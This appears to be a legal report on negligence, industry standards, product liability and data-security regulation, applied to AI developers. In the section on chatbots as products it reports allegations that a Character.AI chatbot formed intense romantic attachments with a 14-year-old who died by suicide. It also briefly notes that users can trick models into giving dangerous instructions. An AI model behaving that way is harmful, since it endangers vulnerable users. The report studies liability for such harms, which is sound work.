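In practice, departing from industry custom probably hurts a defendant more than following it helps. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A company that fails to meet them has to explain why it could not do what its competitors did, but meeting them shows only that the company was no worse than its competitors.

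However, reasonable care does not normally require people to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice, as Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. *The T.J. Hooper* is consistent with this limit, because the radio was already on sale and in use.

### Professional custom in medicine

Courts have traditionally deferred much more to custom in medicine. A patient who sues a doctor usually needs expert witnesses to show that the doctor departed from accepted practice. If doctors disagree, a doctor who follows a recognised minority view has still taken reasonable care.

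In Bolam v. Friern Hospital (1957), the classic English case, a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which the doctor had given without a muscle relaxant or physical restraints. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital.

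The House of Lords qualified this in Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority (1997). A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when nurses called about his breathing. The hospital argued that the doctor would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and an expert supported that choice. The Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, for instance because the experts have not weighed the risks against the benefits. They expected courts to do this rarely, and they ruled against the boy's family.

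The best-known American departure from medical custom is Helling v. Carey (1974). A patient in her early thirties lost much of her sight to glaucoma after her eye doctors went years without measuring her eye pressure. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court still held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, so no jury had to decide the question. The court stressed that the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

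The answer is less obvious under Hand's formula. If a test cost $10, doctors would spend about $250,000 on testing for every case they found, before counting the cost of false alarms. Saving someone's sight might well be worth that much, but reasonable people could disagree. Few other courts have followed the decision.

Courts have reason to defer more to doctors, because jurors cannot easily judge a treatment and a licensing board can discipline a doctor even if no patient sues. Choi adds that customary practice is a workable test where a profession has not agreed on the best method. The drawback is that doctors largely set the standard for their own liability, and fear of liability can in turn change how they practice. For example, American courts began accepting X-ray images as evidence in 1897, two years after the first medical demonstration, and surgeons were soon advised to use X-rays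 in all difficult cases, even if mainly for their own protection.

American malpractice law may be moving closer to the ordinary rule. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute finished a new Restatement on medical malpractice in 2024. It adopts a "reasonable physician" standard, under which courts consider customary practice but aren't bound by it. A Restatement has no legal force until courts adopt it, so the change could take years.

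Software engineers have a weaker claim to such deference because most do not belong to a licensed profession. Choi thinks a custom-based standard would arguably suit AI developers, because their practices are still changing quickly.

### A survey of technology cases

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, studied how American courts use standards. They counted almost any benchmark as a standard, including regulations, technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), company policies and unwritten custom. They searched the legal database Westlaw for terms such as "industry standard" near "liability" and checked the results by hand. This left 107 cases, many of them about products such as ladders, forklifts and cars.

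Courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive proof of reasonable care, and noncompliance is rarely enough by itself to prove a breach. In a 2022 case in Georgia, for example, a federal court accepted that ISO standards were trustworthy and relevant, but refused to tell the jury that violating them was automatically a breach. The same year, in a dispute with a pump and well company, a Washington appeals court rejected the argument that regulations set the standard of care. Courts tend to treat such requirements as a minimum, especially for dangerous activities such as supplying electricity.

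The survey is better evidence of a pattern than of how common it is. Hurwitz and Lu give no percentages, and they say the sample is neither comprehensive nor suitable for statistical analysis. Their search also found only reported decisions that discuss standards, so it would miss a case that a company settled quickly because it had obviously broken an industry standard.

The method is another reason for caution. The researchers summarised the cases themselves, then gave the summaries and an outline to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and drafted the survey chapter for them to revise. They asked it to check for invented cases and quotations, but some errors remain. One footnote attributes a quotation to *The T.J. Hooper* that does not appear in the opinion, and another merges two cases. The main finding is still credible, because the Restatement and jury instructions such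 as New Mexico's support it.

Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the parties argued about whether the jury should hear about a standard at all. Courts worry that jurors will mistake an official-looking document for the law, so they ask whether the standard applies to the defendant and to the risk in question. One court excluded American workplace safety rules from a case against a manufacturer because those rules bind employers, although other courts have admitted them in similar cases. Another court excluded a standard on how to use hammers because jurors might have thought that the injured user had a legal duty to follow it.

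Standards also affect which experts may testify. An expert who explains why a standard is relevant and applies it to the facts is likely to be allowed to testify. In a 2001 New Jersey case, a federal court excluded an expert who had listed the applicable standards in a report but never applied them. Courts have also considered who wrote a standard. A Wisconsin court noted concerns that the committee that wrote one voluntary standard did not represent a broad cross-section of those affected.

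Compliance is one piece of evidence among others by default, but legislation can make it a much stronger defense. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the relevant federal safety standard, though in 2021 a Texas appeals court let a plaintiff challenge this presumption with evidence that the standard was inadequate. A Michigan statute considered by the state's highest court in 2003 went further and made manufacturers of federally approved drugs immune from liability, with some exceptions. Federal law can also override state tort claims. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between several types of restraint.

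### A company's own policies

A company's internal rules are harder to weigh as evidence than an industry standard. Suppose a shop's manual requires staff to check the floor every 15 minutes, but they go 40 minutes without checking and a customer slips. The manual suggests that the shop knew about the danger and considered frequent checks affordable. But the shop may have chosen to be more careful than the law requires, and it would be odd to hold it liable for something that a shop without a manual would not be liable for.

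American states deal with this problem differently. New York excludes internal rules from evidence if they demand more than reasonable care. USLAW's *Internal Policies That Manage Risk Without Raising Standards of Care* describes Branham v. Loews Orpheum Cinemas (2006), in which the court held this after a woman tripped over a child sitting in a cinema aisle and relied on the cinema's policy of checking the aisles every 15 to 20 minutes. New York Appellate Digest's *Allowing in Evidence Internal Rules Which Imposed a Higher Standard of Care* reports that an appeals court ordered a new trial on liability because jurors had seen internal rules, apparently about operating subway trains, that set a higher standard than reasonable care.

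Courts in Texas and Indiana have also refused to let internal policies set the legal standard. In the Texas case of Fulgham, according to an article on JD Supra, the court held that a company's policies were no evidence of the standard of care. In Wal-Mart v. Wright (2002), which involved a manual on mopping up spills, the Indiana Supreme Court reasoned that such rules reflect the company's own subjective view, whereas reasonable care is an objective test.

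Florida courts have been more willing to admit internal policies as evidence, but they do not treat them as decisive. In *Steinberg v. Lomenick* (1988), Florida's Third District Court of Appeal accepted internal policies as "some evidence" of the appropriate standard of care. Marshall Dennehey's *Policies Alone Fall Short* collects later decisions holding that a policy cannot create a duty or establish the standard by itself.

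Discount Tire, a retailer, was sued over a crash that killed a customer and his son. According to a Bloomberg Law article by lawyers who favour the company's side, it had a policy of not servicing tyres more than ten years old, but its staff moved the customer's 14-year-old tyres from the back of the car to the front. One of them came apart four months later, and the car crashed. The plaintiff's own expert had described the policy as "above and beyond" what other retailers did. The appeals court held that the industry standard governed and that breaking the stricter internal policy was not enough.

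A company's policy can matter more in court if the company already had a related legal duty. In *Peal ex rel. Peal v. Smith* (North Carolina Court of Appeals, 1994), employees drank on company premises in violation of a written alcohol policy. The court held that the policy alone did not make the companies liable. But the policy did establish a standard of conduct when combined with employers' existing common-law duty to control their employees in certain circumstances. Allowing and joining in the drinking was evidence that the companies had breached that standard.

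Hurwitz and Lu also found that courts usually treat internal standards as relevant but not decisive. They describe arguments that a company took on a new duty by adopting a policy. Courts generally require more than that, such as proof that someone relied on the policy or that the company's conduct increased the risk. Courts can also consider public claims about compliance. In a 2023 Maryland case, a federal court admitted expert opinion that a company had advertised compliance with a technical standard without testing for it, as relevant to both negligence and breach of warranty.

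The main argument for excluding strict internal policies is that companies would otherwise write weaker ones, or none. That is plausible, since a company can easily replace "every 15 minutes" with "regularly". But exclusion deprives the jury of useful evidence about the terms in Hand's formula. A policy can show that a company foresaw a risk and thought it could afford the precaution, even if the law did not require it. It seems a reasonable compromise to admit the policy for those purposes and tell jurors that it does not set the legal standard, though they may struggle not to treat it as one.

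### Breaking a safety law

Breaking a specific safety law often settles whether someone was negligent. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se, and the standard example is driving at night without lights. The victim still has to prove causation and damage, but not what a reasonable person would have done. Most American states accept the doctrine.

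Whether breaking a statute helps to prove negligence depends on how the statute relates to the accident. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), a man had injured a patient while practising medicine without a licence. New York's highest court held that the jury could not infer negligence from the missing licence alone, because it did not prove that he had treated the patient carelessly.

A 2022 case against the utility Consumers Energy shows the difference between a private standard and a legal one. The court treated an industry electrical code and the company's internal standards only as evidence. But the company had violated a condition of a US Army Corps of Engineers permit, which supported a finding of negligence per se.

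Courts excuse some violations. In Tedla v. Ellman (1939), New York's highest court excused pedestrians who had walked on the wrong side of a road, because following the rule would have put them in more danger. Section 15 of the Restatement also excuses people who use reasonable care in trying to comply. If a statute only requires employers to keep a workplace safe, a court still has to decide what that involved. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts often treat breaches of such general requirements only as evidence of negligence.

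According to van der Merwe and colleagues, however, courts typically treat regulatory compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, unless a legislature has said otherwise. Industry custom gives even less protection to someone who has broken the law. Under the notes to New Mexico's jury instructions, following a custom does not excuse violating a government requirement.

### Standards issued after the event

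Courts are wary of using an industry standard to show what a company should have known before the standard was published. In Fillingane v. Siemens (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove that the information in it had been widely known in 1974.

A later standard can still help prove that a precaution was possible. In Sappington v. Skyjack (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiffs use a standard published after the machine was made. They used its stability requirements to support their argument that a safer design had been feasible, not to show what the manufacturer should have known.

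American courts make a similar distinction when a company improves its own product after an accident. The rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using the improvement to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix a danger. The plaintiff can usually still use it to rebut a claim by the company that the improvement was not feasible. Hurwitz and Lu expect these disputes to become routine for AI systems, which developers often change after release.

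## What does "state of the art" mean for a product?

Product cases often depend on what a manufacturer could have known or done when it made the product. Lawyers discuss this as the "state of the art", a phrase with at least three meanings. It can mean what most manufacturers already do, the best a manufacturer could feasibly do, or the most advanced knowledge that exists.

Suppose most electric bicycle makers protect their batteries with a fuse. A few use a more expensive battery with sensors that shut down any cell that overheats. A university laboratory has published a design for a cell that cannot catch fire, but no factory can make it yet. A company that fits only a fuse meets the state of the art if "state of the art" means common practice, but falls short if it means the best feasible technique. If it means the most advanced knowledge, even the sensors may not be enough.

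### The three levels in German law

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court ranked these meanings in a dispute about a nuclear reactor. The authorities had issued a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium as it runs, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only if it took every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, so the Constitutional Court had to decide whether the open wording was constitutional.

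The judges compared the Atomic Energy Act's standard with two less demanding phrases. If a law refers to "generally recognized technical rules", officials only have to find out what most practitioners think, but the rules lag behind new technology. If a law refers to the "state of the art", a technique can count before the profession has generally accepted it. This keeps the law more up to date but makes the facts harder for officials and judges to establish. The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to scientific knowledge. If the latest science calls for a precaution that nobody can yet build, the authorities have to refuse the licence.

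| | Accepted practice | Best feasible technique | Latest scientific knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| German legal phrase | Generally recognised technical rules | State of the art | State of science and technology |
| Typical evidence | Majority opinion among practitioners, technical standards | Products on the market, tests, expert opinion | Current research |
| What the bicycle company would need | A fuse | Sensors | The fireproof cell, or no sales until someone can make it |
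| Main drawback | Lags behind technology | Courts have to enter technical disputes | May require something nobody can build |

Techniques move between these levels as they mature. Schmitz explains in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that a measure begins as research, usually becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and becomes accepted practice as it spreads. A company that never changes its product can therefore fall below the state of the art.

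In practice, the middle level, "state of the art", can end up close to the lowest, accepted practice. Schmitz notes that German courts presume that technical standards such as Germany's DIN norms reflect accepted practice, unless someone proves otherwise. Yet Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, suggests determining the state of the art from the same kind of standards, or from examples that have worked well in practice. It considers a general definition impossible because the necessary measures differ from case to case. Standards give companies something definite to follow, but some are written by industry associations, which have an interest in getting their existing practice approved.

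The state of the art does not depend on what a particular company can afford. Laws that use the phrase usually account for cost separately, by requiring only measures that are proportionate to the risk. EU law on industrial emissions includes cost in the definition of a related term, "best available techniques", which covers only techniques that an industry can use under economically and technically viable conditions.

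The Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It thought that rigid rules would hold back both technical progress and safety, and that some legal uncertainty was acceptable to avoid this. It also accepted that no operator could rule out an accident with absolute certainty, but it required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still where the possible harm was more serious. Hand's formula includes the cost of precautions, but the court did not mention that cost here.

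### Design defects in American law

American product liability law recognises three types of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a missing screw. A warning defect is a failure to warn adequately of a product's risks. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit has it. Design defects are likely to matter most for AI models, because copies of a model are normally identical.

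Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person has to prove that such a design existed. An expert can describe the design without building a prototype. A jury may consider what the design would have cost and whether it would have made the product less useful or created new dangers.

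According to the official comments, courts have used "state of the art" to mean industry custom, the safest technology in commercial use, or the cutting edge of science, which has caused unfortunate confusion. The comments do not make any of these a complete defence. If a manufacturer shows that its design was the safest in use, the injured person may struggle to prove that a safer one was practical. But a jury can still find a defect if an expert persuades it that a safer design was practical, even if no manufacturer had adopted one.

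In Boatland of Houston v. Bailey (1980), the Texas Supreme Court had to distinguish what was customary from what was feasible. A fishing boat hit a tree stump and threw its driver into the water. The motor kept running, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor if the driver falls out. Boatland had sold the boat in 1971, and one inventor began developing his kill switch only in 1972, but he testified that it had required no technical breakthrough and that racing boats had used kill switches for decades.

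The court defined the state of the art as the scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and practicalities of implementation at the time of manufacture. It held that the jury could hear evidence that no suitable switch had been on the market, because this was relevant to feasibility. It therefore restored the judgment for Boatland. A dissenting judge objected that the evidence showed what the industry did, not what it knew how to do. The objection has some force, since a product's absence from the market can mean either that nobody could make it or that nobody had tried. In *The T.J. Hooper*, by contrast, the tug owner could have bought a radio.

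States also differ on how to judge a design. Since Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), an injured person in California has been able to win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the person can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Hurwitz and Lu report that Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2023 that manufacturers cannot use compliance with regulations or industry standards to show that a design was safe. The court reasoned that such evidence draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct, when the question is whether the product itself was too dangerous.

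Under Section 4 of the Restatement, a product that violates an applicable safety law is defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. Compliance counts in the manufacturer's favour but, as in negligence, is not conclusive.

### AI chatbots as products

Product liability applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a product. Companies can argue that software they run on their own servers and update constantly is a service, and that a chatbot's answers are speech. Garcia v. Character Technologies is the best-known early test of these arguments. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defective because it did not check users' ages properly.

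In May 2025, a federal trial judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

That line is hard to draw for a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app. A tendency to form romantic attachments with teenagers appears only in the conversations, but it may result from how the developer trained the model, which looks like a design decision.

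The ruling came before any trial, so the judge assumed the mother's factual allegations were true and did not decide whether the app was defective. Reports in January 2026 described settlements in Garcia and related suits, on undisclosed terms and subject to court approval. Settlements set no precedent, but Hurwitz and Lu suggest they may still push companies to change their products. The Garcia order is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view, and other courts are free to reject it.

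Courts could take up the same question in other cases. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists several, including one against Character Technologies in federal court in Colorado and two against OpenAI in California state courts, all filed between August and November 2025.

Ramakrishnan nevertheless thinks negligence is a better basis than product liability for claims about frontier models. Product liability may not cover harm from a model that a developer uses only internally, or from how the developer stores the model's weights. Product liability also focuses on consumers' interests, whereas a frontier model could injure people who have never used it.

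Ramakrishnan would, however, borrow one idea from product liability, the malfunction doctrine. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, an injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would make many claims easier to bring, because outsiders would struggle to identify the flaw in a model's training or describe a better method.

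### The development-risk defence in Europe

Since 1985, an EU directive has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Under its development-risk defence, they escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect when they put the product into circulation. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the danger, not whether anyone could have prevented it. Proving that a fireproof cell was impossible to make would not help the bicycle company if scientists already knew that its batteries could catch fire.

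In Commission v. United Kingdom (C-300/95), the European Commission challenged the United Kingdom's version of the defence. British law referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the Commission argued that this wording turned strict liability into something like negligence. In its 1997 judgment, the European Court of Justice agreed that the test was objective and depended on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge, not on what a particular manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. The Commission still lost, because it had not shown that British courts would read the law differently.

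The court added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. Its adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. A European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know about that work, but it would have to take account of a study in an international English-language journal. Tesauro also thought that a single credible warning could defeat the defence, even if most scientists disagreed. For AI, a paper posted openly online would probably be accessible, but a rival laboratory's unpublished test results would not.

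Sometimes a product is known to carry a risk, but no test can show which units are dangerous. In A v. National Blood Authority (2001), 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products sued in the English High Court. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could identify it. Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective because the public had a right to expect clean blood, whether or not the authority could have avoided the infection. The development-risk defence also failed, because it does not cover a known risk, even if no test can find the defect in a particular bag.

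Other judges have taken a different view on parts of this reasoning. In 1999, an Amsterdam court accepted the defence in a case about HIV-infected blood where no available test could have detected the virus. In two later cases about artificial hips, Wilkes v. DePuy (2016) and Gee v. DePuy (2018), English judges held that when courts decide how much safety the public can expect, they may consider whether a risk was avoidable.

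On Burton's reading, AI developers could rarely use the defence for well-known types of failure. Developers know, for example, that users can sometimes trick models into giving dangerous instructions, even if they cannot predict which prompt will work. A case would then depend on whether the model was defective. The public probably has no right to expect a general chatbot to resist every such attempt, but it might have a right to expect much more from one sold for children.

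### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products released by that date stay under the old rules. A Council of the EU corrigendum changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products released that day outside both directives.

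The new directive expressly treats software as a product, which avoids much of the American argument over whether software is a product or a service. Its recitals, the explanatory introduction, extend this to software used through the cloud. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that supplies a defective model as a component of someone else's app can be liable alongside the app's maker, and neither can exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

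Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. In the earlier hypothetical about an escaped computer worm, a family could claim for a ruined home computer, but a company could not claim for its servers. If a hacker exploits a defect in a product, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same.

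A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or a person has a right to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether the product can keep learning after release. A product does not become defective merely because the manufacturer or a competitor later releases a better one. Unlike section 2(b), this test does not require the injured person to describe a reasonable alternative design.

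The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Many European courts traditionally gave claimants much less access to internal documents than the Delaware sellers had, so Reed Smith (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026) expects a significant change in those courts. A judge can also order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, which could matter for a model whose test records are hard for outsiders to understand.

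A court has to presume that a product was defective in any of the following situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

A separate presumption helps people who find it excessively difficult to prove their case because the technology is complex. If they show that the product was likely defective, or that a defect likely caused the damage, the court presumes the part they could not prove. This could be particularly useful against AI developers, who often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

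### Products that change after release

The new directive keeps the development-risk defence but adapts it to products that the manufacturer still controls. A manufacturer has control if, for example, it can supply software updates. That would cover most chatbots, since the developer runs the model and can change it.

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January 2027 with a weakness that nobody has discovered. A researcher publishes a paper about the weakness in June. The developer does nothing, and in September the chatbot gives a user advice that causes an injury. Under the 1985 directive, the defence would depend on what science could reveal in January, so the developer would probably win. Under the new directive, the defence would probably fail because of the June paper. The new directive's wording is not perfectly clear, because it refers to knowledge at release "or" during the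 period of control, but its recitals refer to the whole period.

A manufacturer can also normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from software under its control, from an update, or from the lack of an update necessary for safety. Developers therefore have a strong reason to follow new research for as long as they can update a model. It is less certain how far this applies to models that people download and run themselves, because the developer can publish a corrected version but may be unable to change the copies already in use.

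### National differences

EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer 2026, while twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

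A country's delay matters to injured people because they generally can't sue a private company directly under an EU directive. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't rewrite that law.

Countries may also keep existing rules that exclude the development-risk defence, or exclude it for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies this. Finland will continue to exclude the defence entirely. Hungary limits it for medicines, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer whose model had an undiscoverable defect could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden have also proposed a lower threshold for presuming a defect in complex cases, although Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this.

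The directive leaves negligence claims to national law. The Commission withdrew a proposal for separate AI liability rules in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving the idea, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

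## How have regulators enforced a duty to be reasonable?

Regulators have usually relied on more than the word "reasonable" to enforce a duty to be reasonable. They have spelled out precautions in orders and rules, made companies prove that their precautions were adequate, given official codes weight in court, and required companies to justify their safety measures in writing. These methods have the longest records in data security and workplace safety, partly because agencies in both fields can act before an accident happens.

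### Fair notice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American regulator of companies' data security, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The ban doesn't mention passwords or firewalls, but the Atlantic Council's *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (2024) counts 47 cases in which the FTC has used it against poor security. Most companies settled, so courts seldom had to decide what the ban required.

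The hotel group Wyndham contested the FTC's claims that its data security was unreasonable. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text, and one hotel's system used "micros", the name of the software's developer, as both username and password. The FTC also said Wyndham failed to monitor its network for malware from the first attack, which the hackers then used again. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required.

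In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument that the company lacked fair notice of what the law required. The court said a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful, and is not entitled to "such precision as would eliminate all close calls". The judges read the statute as requiring a cost-benefit analysis much like Learned Hand's negligence formula.

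As the FTC described it, Wyndham's security clearly fell short, with no firewalls at all at critical points in its network. A 2007 FTC guidebook had recommended firewalls, strong passwords and encryption, though not as legal requirements. The FTC had also published complaints against other companies with similar failings. The judges thought the guidebook and the complaints could both have warned Wyndham, although they doubted that businesses in 2008 knew to read FTC complaints. They found the settlements in those cases of little use as guidance because the companies had admitted no liability.

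The appeal came before any trial, so the court did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair. The FTC had also accused Wyndham of deception over the promise in its privacy policy to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to maintain firewalls, but that claim was not part of the appeal. Wyndham settled in December 2015 and agreed to yearly audits against the payment card industry's security standard. Passing an audit would count as meeting the settlement's requirement for a security programme.

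### Specific orders

Courts have been stricter about the orders that the FTC issues once it has found a violation. LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. In 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on its billing manager's computer, against company policy, which made the manager's documents folder visible to other users. By 2007, the folder contained a file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading. LabMD refused, and Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

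The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and to maintain it for at least twenty years. The Eleventh Circuit threw the order out in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's careless security had been an unfair practice, but found the order unenforceable.

The judges imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's programme lacked a particular measure. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme does not need it, and an equally qualified FTC expert would disagree. The judge could not tell from the order which expert was right, so the FTC could not prove a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than "more likely than not". If the judge ordered LabMD to add the measure anyway, the FTC could come back for another,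 and then another, until the court was in effect running the business. An order requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been enforceable.

The reasoning in LabMD doesn't make every duty of reasonable care unenforceable. Juries in negligence cases regularly choose between experts, but they decide on the balance of probabilities and usually award compensation for a harm that has already happened. LabMD, by contrast, faced penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. The ruling also came from a single appeals court, and TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, considers the case a weak one that the FTC had many chances to drop.

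The FTC still changed its data security orders in 2019, adding more specific security requirements and new duties for senior managers (Inside Privacy, *FTC Summarizes 2019 Changes to Data Security Orders*). It also tightened its control of the outside assessors who check whether companies comply. Assessors must keep their working papers, and the FTC decides every two years whether to approve each assessor (*New and improved FTC data security orders*, 2020). Senior officers must certify compliance each year. In *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, Milch and Bieler (2020) noted that the newest orders had dropped "reasonableness", but they doubted that the replacement put the FTC on much firmer legal ground.

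### The Safeguards Rule

An order binds only one company, but the FTC can also write a rule for a whole sector. Its Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses outside the banking system, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and tax preparers. The original version, in force from 2003, required a security programme "appropriate" to the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data, which is close to the wording of the LabMD order. The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) kept that language and added more detailed requirements.

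| | Original rule | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify reasonably foreseeable risks | Do so in writing, using stated criteria |
| Person in charge | One or more employees | A single "Qualified Individual" |
| Testing | Regular testing or monitoring | Continuous monitoring, or yearly simulated attacks plus scans every six months |
| Encryption | No specific requirement | Required, unless it is infeasible and the Qualified Individual approves an effective alternative |
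| Report to the board | No requirement | In writing, at least once a year |

An outsider with access to the company's records can check most of the right-hand column, such as whether a scan took place in the last six months, without deciding what is reasonable. The rule still leaves room for judgment, but it often makes a named person responsible for exercising it. For example, a company must use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, unless its Qualified Individual has approved an equivalent in writing.

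The definition of encryption shows how the FTC tried to keep the rule's details from going out of date. The first draft covered any process that made data hard to read without a key. Some commenters objected that this protected customers too little and wanted the definition tied to current cryptographic or industry standards. The FTC agreed that the definition had to refer to some technical standard, because a company could otherwise have scrambled data in an easily reversible way and called it encryption. Naming an approved method would also have prevented this, but the rule would have needed rewriting whenever the method became obsolete. The final text, as given in the FTC's guide for businesses, requires encryption to be "consistent with current cryptographic standards", so the requirement becomes more demanding as those standards improve.

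The FTC began the review that led to these precise requirements in 2016. Industry groups opposed most of the changes, while consumer groups and security experts generally supported them. The commissioners approved the rule three to two and modeled it on New York's rules for financial companies, according to JD Supra's *FTC Sharpens Its Cyber Enforcement Tool* (2021). Some requirements took effect only in June 2023. Companies with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers do not have to write the risk assessment or report to their boards.

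### Who has to prove it

European law kept the open wording and changed who has to prove compliance. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to take "appropriate" security measures, given the state of the art, the cost and the risk. In July 2019, the media revealed that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's systems and published data on more than six million people. One of those people sued the agency for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that criminals might misuse her data. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

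She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how to interpret the regulation. The resulting judgment, *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), was the first specifically about the GDPR's security requirements, according to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024). The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate, because the regulation requires organisations to manage risk, not to eliminate it. The duty is therefore one of effort, but the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The court reasoned that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect.

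A national judge must first identify the risks and how likely and severe they were, then examine whether the measures suited them. The judge must look at how the organisation applied the measures and what effect they had in practice, not only at its intentions or written policy. An expert report is not enough by itself, and it may be unnecessary, for example if an independent public authority has recently carried out a review.

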